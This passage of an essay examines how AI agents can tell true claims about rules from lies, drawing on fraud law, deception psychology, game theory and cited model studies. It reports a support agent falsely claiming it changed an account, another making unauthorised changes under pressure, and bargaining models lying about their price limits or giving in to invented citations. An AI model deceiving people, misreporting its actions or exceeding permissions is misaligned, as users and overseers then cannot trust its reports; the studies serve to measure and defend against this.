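American courts have faced the same question, most prominently in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Field v. Mans* (1995). In June 1987, William and Norinne Field sold real estate for $462,500 to a company that Philip Mans controlled. The company still owed them $187,500, which Mans personally guaranteed. The mortgage made the whole unpaid balance due if the company transferred the property without the Fields' consent.

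That October, the company transferred it without telling them. The next day Mans wrote to ask the Fields to waive the clause, without mentioning that the transfer had already happened. They offered to waive it for $10,500, he offered $500, and the correspondence ended. Property prices then collapsed. Mans filed for bankruptcy in December 1990, and the Fields learned of the transfer two months later, after their lawyer found it at the registry of deeds.

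Bankruptcy can release people from their debts, but not from those they obtained by fraud. The bankruptcy court found that Mans's letters were false representations, yet it ruled against the Fields because a prudent person would have checked whether he had transferred the property. The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test, because victims of fraud have to show only that their reliance on a false statement was justifiable, which is less demanding than showing that it was reasonable.

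The Court took an example from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. A seller says that a piece of land is free of encumbrances. The buyer's reliance on that statement is justifiable even though the buyer could have walked across the street to the register of deeds and discovered an unpaid mortgage.

There are limits to relying on someone's word. A buyer who inspects a horse and accepts the seller's word that it is sound cannot recover if the horse has only one eye. A buyer also may not ignore a warning sign of deceit. The Fields may have had such a warning, because in 1988 Mr. Field's boss told him that somebody else was claiming to own the property. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether they had met the standard.

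Some courts are less forgiving. The Supreme Court counted 46 states that had set a standard for fraud cases by late 1978. Thirty-six required something like justifiable reliance, five required reasonable reliance, and five required only that the victim had actually relied on the lie. The Court put New Jersey in the largest group, citing a 1967 decision that mentioned the one-eyed horse. But *New Jersey Court Analyzes Reasonable Reliance on Representation Made in Property Sale* (O'Donnell, 2026) describes an April 2026 decision in which a New Jersey trial court required reasonable reliance. The buyer complained of a false claim about the rules, namely how many units it could build on a site without special permission, and the court dismissed the complaint.

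Under the standard in *Field v. Mans*, an agent that believed a lying bystander without opening the rules page could well have relied justifiably. The targets in Wang and colleagues' games would have had a weaker case, because the true rules were in their own prompts. An agent that overlooks those rules is more like a buyer who fails to notice that a horse has one eye than a buyer who doesn't cross the street to check a registry.

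### Why a rule for compensation is a poor rule for belief

In the land-records example, the speaker is the seller and has an obvious interest in the sale. The law still lets the buyer rely on the seller. Philosophers on both sides would regard a strong enough interest as a defeater, but they are addressing a different question from the legal one.

At the oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, the Fields' lawyer quoted Judge Frank Easterbrook's view that victims of intentional wrongs "need not take special precautions". The Court similarly explained that a debtor who has committed fraud has a weaker claim to consideration. These are reasons for making the liar bear the loss, but they don't make the liar's claim any more likely to be true.

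Also, when a court asks whether a victim relied justifiably, it already knows or assumes that the statement was false and the speaker meant to deceive. It only has to decide who should pay. An agent has to decide what to believe before it knows any of this, so its policy has to work for true statements, lies and honest mistakes.

Winning the right to recover a loss is also much worse than avoiding the loss. The Fields sold their property in 1987 and were still in court in late 1995, trying to preserve their claim against Mans, who had gone bankrupt. Justice Ginsburg wrote in a separate opinion that they might still lose on other grounds, because Mans had taken on the debt months before he wrote the letters. An agent that loses an auction to an anonymous account may not have anyone to sue.

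The legal standard also takes account of what a particular victim knows and can notice, so that, in the Court's words, "Naifs may recover". This is fair when the alternative is to let a swindler keep the money because the victim was easy to swindle. But it would be a bad guide to how much a victim should check beforehand. A buyer who knows nothing about horses has more reason to bring a vet, and an agent that is bad at recognising false claims about parsers has more reason to read the rules, even if a court would be more likely to forgive it for not doing so.

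Justifiable reliance helps only victims of fraud. If the bystander sincerely but mistakenly believed in the cap, the agent that bid 3 would still lose the item, and a court would have no fraud to remedy.

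## Telling sound claims from unsound ones

An agent needs to be able to tell true rule claims from false ones. If it believed none of them, no false claim could mislead it, but it would lose whatever the true ones were worth. Psychologists have measured people's ability to tell true claims from false ones for decades, and researchers have recently begun to measure it in language models.

### Vigilance and distrust

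Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, that guard against being misinformed by others. Vigilance differs from distrust because vigilant people still accept most of what they hear. The paper describes it as "the opposite of blind trust" and compares it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also keep track of where everyone is heading, usually without noticing, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly.

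Some of this vigilance concerns the source. A good informant has to be competent, as Fricker also requires, and benevolent, meaning that they intend to share what they know. Both qualities depend on the topic and the occasion. In one of their examples, Joan is generally trustworthy about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

A hearer can also be vigilant about a message's content by comparing it with what it already believes. If the two conflict, the hearer can reject the message or revise its own belief, depending on which it is more confident about. An agent whose prompt allows ten turns can notice a conflict when its counterparty says the game closes after three. But if the prompt doesn't specify how the parser handles a garbled reply, a false claim about this won't conflict with anything the agent believes, so the agent can judge the claim only by its source.

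Research on children suggests that people assess their informants from an early age. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which 16-month-olds noticed when someone misused a familiar word, three-year-olds preferred informants who were kind and had been accurate before, and four-year-olds could predict that a dishonest informant would say something false. These experiments show that people can evaluate speakers, but not that they always do.

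### Presuming that people tell the truth

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, thinks people mostly don't tell sound claims from unsound ones. According to his truth-default theory, summarised in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion. Without a trigger, the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them. He considers this habit sensible because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down without it.

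In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), Levine writes that psychologists often plant an assistant among the participants in an experiment, and the real participants almost never suspect it, so their accuracy at spotting this lie is close to zero. When researchers ask people to judge whether a speaker is lying, accuracy rises to slightly better than chance, but Levine argues that the question itself makes them think of lying.

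Older evidence that people believe statements by default comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whose team showed people statements about invented words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Distracted participants later tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed them first and failed to correct them. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. The effect disappeared when other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father".

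Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could recognise a trigger if they weren't already watching for one. Street (2015), in *ALIED*, adds that Levine's theory is hard to test because its list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that makes someone suspicious could count as one. Street thinks people make an informed guess when they have no good evidence about a particular statement. They usually guess that it is true because most statements are, but police officers, who expect lies, tend to guess that it is false. People can make either guess equally fast, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that belief always comes first.

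Street's explanation seems the most convincing, but all three accounts imply that an agent should worry about rule claims that look routine. For example, a claim about how a form handles large numbers may not raise suspicion and may come up in a setting where such claims are usually true.

Making people generally suspicious doesn't help them much in telling lies from truths. Levine reports that it makes them better at spotting lies but worse at recognising truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, defend experiments in which distrust made people less accurate overall. Levine doubts this result because it conflicts with hundreds of earlier findings.

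Specific information helps more. Street cites a 2013 experiment in which people who knew the motive behind each statement judged almost perfectly whether it was true. Levine finds that people do much better when they can consider motives and check facts, and in *Automated Trust* (2026) he calls fact-checking the gold standard. But knowing about a motive doesn't always protect a listener. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, people who learned that a speaker had a motive to lie were less likely to believe the speaker's account of sexual harassment, unless the account was of high quality.

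### Taking motives into account

Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, worked out how much an ideal listener should discount advice from someone with a stake in it. Their speaker cares partly about the listener's reward, *R*<sub>L</sub>, and partly about its own, *R*<sub>S</sub>. The value it places on an outcome is

λ*R*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − λ)*R*<sub>S</sub>,

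where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker gives a piece of advice with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably it picks the advice it values most. The listener then works backwards, asking how likely the speaker would have been to give this advice if it were good and if it were bad.

Suppose a speaker recommends card A over card B to a listener who initially thinks the two are equally likely to be better. The better card is worth 1 to the listener and the other is worth 0. The speaker may also receive a referral bonus worth 1 for card A. Let β be 4, and suppose the speaker expects the listener to follow the advice.

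If λ is 0.5 and there is a bonus, a speaker who knows that card A is better values recommending A at 1 and recommending card B at 0, so it recommends A 98% of the time. If B is better, the speaker values both recommendations at 0.5 and picks A half the time. When the speaker recommends A, the probability that A is better is therefore 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50), or 66%. The same method gives the other entries in this table.

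| Speaker's concern for the listener (λ) | Chance A is better, no bonus | Chance A is better, with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 51% |

The bonus hardly matters when the speaker cares about the listener. When a selfish speaker gets a bonus, the listener ends up at 51%, almost where it started. The advice is then nearly uninformative, but it is not evidence that card B is better. Likewise, a rival's warning about a cap is not evidence that there is no cap.

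To test the model, Oktar and colleagues asked 626 American adults to judge recommendations for a credit card, a house and a medicine. For the credit card, the recommendation came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who received a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. People's average judgments correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99 in the three scenarios, although the researchers had fitted three of the model's parameters to the participants' answers. In another experiment, where the speaker and the listener shared the payoff, larger incentives made people trust the advice more, so they were apparently not just applying a rule like "distrust anyone who gets paid".

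Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave similar scenarios to language models. They asked each model how trustworthy the speaker was, how attractive the incentive was and how good the product was, then compared the last answer with what the rational model predicts from the other two. For four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91. Smaller models did worse, as did three models trained to reason at length, one of which, DeepSeek-R1, averaged only 0.33.

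Wu and colleagues then used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. For the three models they tested, the correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. The rational model generally fitted answers about short segments better than answers about long ones, which suggests that the extra material distracted the models from the speaker's motives.

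A low correlation doesn't prove that a language model misjudged the products, because the language model may have used relevant information that the rational model leaves out. The language models tested are also several generations old. But a negotiation is more like a sponsored video than a tidy scenario, because a rule claim usually comes mixed with offers, pleasantries and arguments, and no one states how large the speaker's incentive is. An honest speaker can also be mistaken about the rules, and Wu and colleagues did not test how models judge competence.

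### Sensitivity and bias

One hearer may reject more lies than another because it detects them better or because it rejects more claims of every kind. Signal detection theory separates these explanations using two rates. For rule claims, the hit rate *H* is the share of true claims that a hearer accepts, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of false claims it accepts.

The theory assumes that each claim produces some level of conviction in the hearer, which accepts the claim if its conviction exceeds a threshold. Conviction varies from claim to claim and forms two bell curves of equal width, one for true claims and one for false ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. Bias, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The formulas are

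*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28. A positive *c* means that the hearer is reluctant to accept claims, and a negative *c* means that it accepts them readily.

Suppose one hearer accepts 80% of true rule claims and 10% of false ones. Its sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and its bias is −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. A second hearer rejects nearly all claims, accepting 14% of true ones and 10% of false ones. Since *z*(0.14) is −1.08, its sensitivity is −1.08 + 1.28 = 0.20, and its bias is 1.18. Both hearers would get the same score on a test that contained only false claims, because each accepts 10% of them.

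| Hearer | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminates well | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Refuses nearly everything | 14% | 10% | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| Believes nearly everything | 90% | 86% | 0.20 | −1.18 |
| People, on average | 61% | 53% | 0.20 | −0.18 |

*Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports that, in Bond and DePaulo's review of more than 200 studies, people correctly judged 61% of true statements and 47% of lies, and believed the other 53% of lies. A person with these average rates would be no better at telling truth from lies than someone who believed nearly everything.

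How trusting people are seems to affect their bias more than their sensitivity. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports a large replication in which more trusting people believed more statements but were neither better nor worse at detecting lies. A judge that believes more statements can even be more accurate. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) compared four language models as judges of lies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the most accurate and the most inclined to call statements true.

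High sensitivity may not be enough when most claims are false. If 90 out of 100 rule claims are true, the hearer that discriminates well accepts 72 true claims and one false one. If only 10 are true, it accepts eight true claims and nine false ones, so more than half of the claims it accepts are false.

### Seven models and a user who disagrees

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, used these measures to test whether language models can tell a valid correction from manipulation. They gave seven models questions in law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics and, for each model, kept the ones it answered consistently. A simulated user then disputed the model's answer, pushing a wrong answer if the model had been right and the right answer if it had been wrong. Giving in counted as a hit when the user was right and a false alarm when the user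 was wrong.

The user's messages never explained why the answer was wrong. The user disagreed, kept repeating the answer, claimed expertise or cited a textbook. The textbooks were real if the user was right and invented otherwise, but the messages never described the books' contents and the models couldn't look them up. A neutral request to double-check showed how often answers changed without pressure. The baseline test used about 23,000 conversations.

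The table shows how often each model gave in to a user who simply disagreed, sometimes after stating an occupation, and to one who cited a textbook.

| Model | Disagreement: gave in to wrong / right user | *d′* | *c* | Citation: gave in to wrong / right user | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 40% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 14% / 70% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 14% / 67% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
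| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 97% / 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 78% / 86% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% / 84% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 81% / 91% | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% / 90% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 74% / 86% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | – | – | 96% / 98% | – | – |

Only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling sound claims from unsound ones. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly every claim, so it would have come first on a test that measured only whether models accept valid corrections. For the same reason, its sensitivity and bias can't be estimated reliably.

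Citations made five models more likely to give in to a correction and four models worse at telling good corrections from bad ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed most, abandoning a correct answer 97% of the time when the user named a book that didn't exist. Its negative sensitivity is not reliably different from zero, but it clearly wasn't separating good corrections from bad ones. A counterparty could just as easily invent a citation, such as section 4.2 of a platform's bidding policy.

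Stronger wording had little effect. In almost every combination of model and pressure, the model was most likely to give in to the first challenge, and the GPT-6 models gave in less often when the wording was stronger. When the researchers asked models why they had changed an answer, most credited the user's message, but Ministral 3 8B denied that the message had influenced it in 31% of the cases where it had given in to a wrong user. Human coders often disagreed about how to classify these explanations, so that figure is less certain than the others.

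The sensitivity scores are limited because the users who were right and the users who were wrong disputed different questions. The questions a model gets wrong may be harder for it to reconsider, which would affect how often it accepts a valid correction.

### An instruction to demand evidence

Basta and colleagues also tried to improve three of the models by adding an instruction to the system prompt. If a user only insisted or claimed expertise, the model was to re-check its answer and change it only if the re-check supported the change. If the user gave an argument or evidence, the model was to work through it, and if the user gave no reason, to ask for one.

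The instruction mostly made the models harder to persuade, whether the user was right or wrong. When the user claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna gave in to a wrong user 1% of the time instead of 7%, but it also accepted valid corrections 32% of the time instead of 61%. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to a wrong user who claimed expertise 11% of the time instead of 97%, and it accepted valid corrections 38% of the time instead of 99%. Ministral 3 3B hardly changed overall.

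When users cited textbooks, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 96% to 70%, and Llama still accepted 97% of valid corrections. This was the only case in which the instruction improved discrimination more than a simple warning not to agree too easily, and Llama had a lot of room to improve.

The test put the instruction at a disadvantage because the scripted users never answered questions. A model that asked for a reason got none, even if the user was right and could have explained the mistake in a sentence. The instruction might work better when the other side can offer something the agent can check. Still, *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off. Warning agents that an adviser might be manipulative gave them some protection from bad advice but also made them benefit less from good advice. A separate "vigilance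 harness" protected them better from bad advice but reduced the benefit of good advice by about as much as the warning did.

### When the system reports the answer

In their other study, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer-support agents. In each of 30 invented cases, a user asked to change an account's email address. The policy allowed the change only if the support console, which checked verification codes automatically, showed that the code was valid. The agent saw one of three notes: the code was valid, the code was invalid, or nobody had attempted verification. The user then pressured the agent by claiming authority, saying that others agreed, citing a source or repeating the demand.

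Five of the seven models made no unauthorised changes in the 960 conversations each had without valid verification. Each of the five also carried out at least 98% of the requests that the console had verified. They included Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, which had readily abandoned correct answers in the other study.

These results correspond to a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 5.3, taking the acceptance rate for valid requests as 98% and counting half a violation in 960 because *z*(0) is infinite. In the other study, no model reached 1.8 without the added instruction, and the best score with it was about 1.9. The first score is higher because the console had already settled the question and the models didn't need to judge the user, not because they had become better at judging people.

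The other two models failed in different ways. Ministral 3 3B made 77 unauthorised changes in 960 conversations, mostly after the user claimed authority. Ministral 3 8B made only 12, but it refused half of the verified requests. In another fifth of the verified requests, it told the user it had changed the address when it had not. A principal who relied on that report would be wrong about the account, but checking the tool state would show the old address.

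The support-desk study suggests that a report from the system can protect even an easily persuaded model from false claims about rules. Designers would do better to supply such reports than to rely on a model's ability to spot lies. However, the agents' prompt also included instructions to treat the console as authoritative and to refuse without a valid report, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the report from that of the instructions.

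The users also disputed answers and permissions rather than how the system worked. No user claimed that the console showed "invalid" for every code during an outage, or that a change would remain pending until the code cleared. Such claims challenge the reliability of the system's report, as did the claim in Wang and colleagues' bargaining games that the display swapped the two shares. An agent that resists "I'm a specialist, so please make the change" might still believe a user who says the console is broken.

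The console's note appeared in the same message as the user's request, marked only by the label "[System]". Anyone can type that label, but no user forged a report.

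## What the counterparty's interests reveal about its claim

When no system report settles a claim about the rules, an agent can still ask what the speaker gains from being believed and whether the speaker is acting as it would if the claim were true. Economists have formally modeled both questions since the early 1980s.

### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a message that the sender gives up nothing to send, that the hearer can't verify, and that affects the outcome only by changing what the hearer does. A counterparty's description of a parser is cheap talk unless it comes with evidence.

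Suppose a rival in the auction knows whether the system resets bids above 3 to zero. If there is no cap, the rival wants the agent to believe there is one and bid 3 instead of 15. If there is a cap, the rival wants the agent to remain unaware of it, bid 15 and have the bid reset to zero. Either way, the rival profits from the agent's mistake. Believing the opposite of what the rival says wouldn't help, because a rival that expected this would start warning agents about real caps. The only policy the rival can't exploit is to ignore what it says about caps.

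Game theorists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a lecture for an MIT course, explains that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium and that some have no informative one. These include games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and games in which the speaker always wants the same yes-or-no decision from the hearer. A buyer who wants the hearer to accept $18, whether or not a higher price would trigger an audit, is in the second kind of game.

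Most counterparties share some interests with the agent, so their claims can carry some information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly differ from the hearer's will in effect report only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose a marketplace takes between 0 and 10 hours to settle a payment, with every length equally likely, and only the seller knows how long. The buyer wants its van to arrive at the moment of settlement, and its loss grows with the square of the error. The seller has the same kind of loss but wants the van an hour later, to have time to pack. If the buyer believed the seller's exact figures, the seller would add an hour to each one. Once the buyer learned to subtract the hour, the seller would add two.

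The seller can credibly say only whether settlement takes less or more than 3 hours. The buyer sends the van after 1.5 hours if the seller says "less" and after 6.5 hours if it says "more". If settlement takes exactly 3 hours, the seller wants the van at hour 4, which is 2.5 hours from both times, so it doesn't care which message it sends. It prefers to say "less" if settlement takes less than 3 hours and "more" if it takes longer.

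If the seller wants the van *b* hours late, the dividing line is at 5 − 2*b* hours. When *b* reaches 2.5, the line reaches zero and the seller can't credibly say anything. When *b* is 0.5, the seller can credibly distinguish three ranges instead of two.

Rules often have only a few possible values, which makes it easier for a counterparty to be honest about them. If settlement always takes either 2 or 8 hours, the seller who wants one extra hour has little reason to lie, because a lie would move the van by six hours.

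A speaker with a strong interest in the outcome can still be credible about details that don't affect that interest. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, wants to sell one, doesn't care which, and knows which the buyer would value more. The seller has no reason to lie about this, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a seller has little reason to lie about which of two payment forms is broken, unless one carries a lower fee for the seller. Wolitzky also questions whether this kind of honesty survives when the speaker slightly prefers one option.

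### How bargaining models lie and believe

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, five models bargained against copies of themselves over goods such as rice, salt and bananas. For up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each sent a message and named a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some games, one side knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's.

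GPT-5.2 rated how honestly the informed side spoke about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful even against its own interest. All five models averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. In another game, where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose real limit for a loaf of bread was $1.32 wrote that it couldn't go below $2.30, and it got that price.

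GPT-5.2 was probably a lenient judge. On a sample of games, it gave only about 3% of sellers the score for outright lying, while Claude Fable 5 gave it to 25% and GLM 5.2 to 13%. One of the researchers rated 20 games without seeing the models' ratings and was stricter on average than all three.

GPT-5.2 also rated the uninformed side as mildly credulous, with averages between 2.25 and 2.69, mostly a little above GLM 5.2's ratings.

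But the informed agents didn't gain from lying. Standard theory predicts that the informed side will get most of the surplus, yet with all five models the uninformed side got more. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, got 70% of the surplus as the buyer when only the seller knew both limits. Uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of games, and informed agents conceded more than when both sides knew everything. The uninformed side seems to have done better because it asked for a lot, not because it detected the lies.

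Buyers could also fail to use true statements. A GPT-5.2 seller correctly told a buyer that $1.20 was its "bare-minimum" for two pounds of bananas. The buyer had bid $1.40 in that round, but it raised its bid to $1.55 in the next and paid that.

Training a model for profit also made it less honest. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its own profit as the reward, its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. One trained seller charged more on average than its buyers' limits, so the buyers lost money on their deals. When the researchers removed the messages, this seller still asked for high prices but closed deals in 30% of games instead of 76%, so its messages had apparently helped persuade buyers. As in Wang and colleagues' search for profitable prompts, nobody had rewarded lying directly.

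If lying has no penalty, an agent shouldn't expect a model that bargains for profit to be more honest about how a parser works than about its own costs.

### A claim without a link

Another family of models assumes that a speaker can withhold facts but can't misstate them. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) were among the first to develop such models. In Milgrom's model, a salesman earns a commission and may report or conceal any piece of data about a product. His reports can be vague but never false, perhaps because the buyer can demand a demonstration.

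Suppose a seller trades on one of five marketplaces, which allow refunds for 0, 7, 14, 21 or 28 days, and the buyer thinks all five are equally likely. The seller can send a link to the refund rules or say nothing. If nobody sent links, the buyer would expect 14 days on average, so a seller with a 28-day window would do better to send one. Once those sellers do, the buyer expects an average of 10.5 days from a silent seller, so sellers with 21 days gain by sending links too. The buyer then expects 7 days from a silent seller, so sellers with 14 days start sending links, followed by those with 7. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends when only sellers who offer no refunds stay silent and the buyer treats silence as meaning no refunds.

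Milgrom proves that the salesman reveals everything relevant. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will never send a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would. But the buyer's opinions are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and disclosure as two extremes of a continuum. A claim about a rule falls between them, because the counterparty can lie in chat but can't link to a marketplace rule that doesn't exist. The agent should therefore treat an unsupported claim much as it would treat silence in Milgrom's model. This holds only if the agent opens the link and the counterparty didn't write the linked page.

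How much a missing link matters depends on how likely an honest speaker was to include one. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to a claim before considering the missing link, and *q* the chance that a speaker with a true claim would have linked to the rule. If false claims never come with a genuine link, Bayes' rule gives

P(true | no link) = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)].

With *p* at 50%, the results are:

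| Chance that an honest speaker would include a link (*q*) | Probability that the claim is true, given no link |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 0% | 50% |

The argument is weak when *q* is low, and the most common reason for a low *q* is that the speaker has no proof. A bidder may have learned about a cap from an error message it can't show anyone, and it can't prove that it has nothing to show. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves that a hearer should be more sceptical the more evidence it expects the speaker to have. Rappoport cites a finding that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence. By the same logic, a missing link should count more against the marketplace's operator than against another bidder.

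Proof can also reveal information that an honest counterparty could reasonably keep private. A screenshot of the seller's settings might support the claim that eBay automatically declines offers under £60, but it might also show the price at which the site automatically accepts.

The hearer may not know that proof exists. An agent that has never heard of a marketplace's public rules page won't notice that the counterparty failed to link to it, so it will trust the claim more than it should. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that unless the hearer is both strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the speaker's preferences, even competition between speakers generally isn't enough to bring out the truth.

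Asking "Where can I read that?" helps with this problem. It also raises *q*, because an honest speaker who hadn't thought to include a link now has a reason to send one.

A counterparty can mislead an agent even with a genuine link, by picking a favourable clause and leaving out the rest. Milgrom analysed a sale in which the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything unreported is no better than the worst piece reported. An agent that receives two convenient clauses from a long rulebook should likewise assume that the other clauses are no more favourable to the counterparty's claim.

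### An offer that makes no sense if the claim is true

A counterparty's offer can be evidence against its claim. In the message from Wang and colleagues, the counterparty claimed that the display swapped the two shares, and it proposed 95 for itself and 5 for the agent. If the claim were true, the counterparty would lose 25 under its own proposal, when it could get zero by making no deal. A profit-seeking counterparty that believed its claim would have entered the shares the other way round.

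The agent doesn't know that the counterparty's cost is 30, but whatever that cost is, a counterparty that cares about profit has no reason to open by giving away 95 of 100 units.

Suppose that after hearing the claim, but before seeing the offer, the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the display swaps the shares. This is very generous. Suppose also that a counterparty with a true claim would make this offer 2% of the time, through confusion or kindness, and that a counterparty with a false claim would make it 80% of the time, since the story is useful to it only with an offer like this. Then

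P(swapped | offer) = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 2.4%.

An agent that accepts gains 65 if the claim is true and loses 25 if it is false. Its expected surplus is 65*p* − 25(1 − *p*) = 90*p* − 25, where *p* is now the probability it assigns to the claim after seeing the offer. Accepting therefore makes sense only if *p* is above about 28%.

The 2% is a guess, so it is worth seeing what happens if confusion or kindness is more common.

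| Chance of this offer if the claim is true | Probability that the claim is true | Agent's expected surplus from accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | −22.8 |
| 10% | 11% | −15 |
| 20% | 20% | −7 |
| 40% | 33% | +5 |

With the original 2%, accepting makes sense only if the agent starts out at least about 94% sure of the swap. An agent that did this calculation would have refused the 95/5 split that GPT-OSS-120B accepted in all 20 games.

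The same test works on the message in which the counterparty redefined surplus as 100 minus a player's own share. The counterparty had proposed 75 for itself and wrote, "I was actually offering you the better deal." If its formula were right, it should have asked for as small a share as possible.

The test fails when the counterparty would make the same offer whether or not its claim is true. A profit-seeking buyer that claims a price band of $18 to $30 will offer $18 whether the band is real or invented, so the offer is no evidence about whether the band exists.

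### Turning the offer around

The agent could also test the claim by proposing the reverse split, recorded as 5 for the counterparty and 95 for the agent. If the display swaps the shares, the counterparty would receive 95 and should accept at once. If the claim is a lie, accepting would leave the counterparty 25 worse off than refusing, so it should refuse.

This test separates honest speakers from liars, but it leaves the agent worse off when the speaker is honest. If the claim is true and the counterparty accepts, the agent is bound to a deal that gives it 5 units and loses 25, and it learns that the display swaps the shares when the game is already over. If the counterparty refuses, the agent has confirmed that it should turn down the original offer, which it could have done anyway. Asking in a message whether the counterparty *would* accept the mirror image avoids the risk, but a liar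 can say yes without being bound to the deal.

A less extreme counter-offer works better. The table shows each side's surplus if the counterparty accepts.

| Recorded split (counterparty / agent) | If the shares are swapped: counterparty / agent | If they are not: counterparty / agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 95 | 65 / −25 | −25 / 65 |
| 30 / 70 | 40 / 0 | 0 / 40 |
| 50 / 50 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |

At 30/70, the agent can't end up below zero on either reading. An honest counterparty should gladly accept, because it would gain 40 instead of losing 25, while a liar would gain nothing by accepting.

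An even split is the better deal but a weaker test, because a liar might well accept it. The agent gets 20 however the display works, so it no longer needs to know how the display works. If the counterparty supposedly asked for only 5 units and then refuses 50, it will have trouble explaining why.

### Agreements that depend on the claim

A contingent agreement, such as a warranty, has terms that depend on a fact the parties will learn later. A seller who knows that a bike's frame is sound can promise a refund if it cracks and expect to pay nothing, but the same promise is expensive for a seller who knows about a hidden crack.

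With the swapped shares, the agent could accept on condition that the deal is void unless the system credits it with 95 units. If the claim is true, the agent gains 65 and the counterparty gets the deal it said it was offering. If the claim is false, both get zero. The agent's expected surplus is therefore 65*p*, where *p* is the probability that the claim is true, and it is never negative. At a *p* of 2.4%, the agent expects to gain 1.6, compared with an expected loss of 0.6 from the mirror image and 22.8 from accepting outright.

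However, the condition has to bind, and Wang and colleagues' game has no action for conditional acceptance. An agent that wrote "only if I receive 95" in the chat and then accepted would have accepted unconditionally. In that game, the agent would do better to refuse or propose an even split.

If a platform enforces conditions, an agent can often turn the counterparty's warning into a clause. Suppose the buyer of the H100 rental says that any price above $30 may trigger an audit and delay the rental. The seller can ask for $60 and let the buyer cancel for free if an audit causes a delay. This protects a buyer who was honestly worried about delays. If the buyer invented the audit, the clause never applies and the seller earns $20 above its cost.

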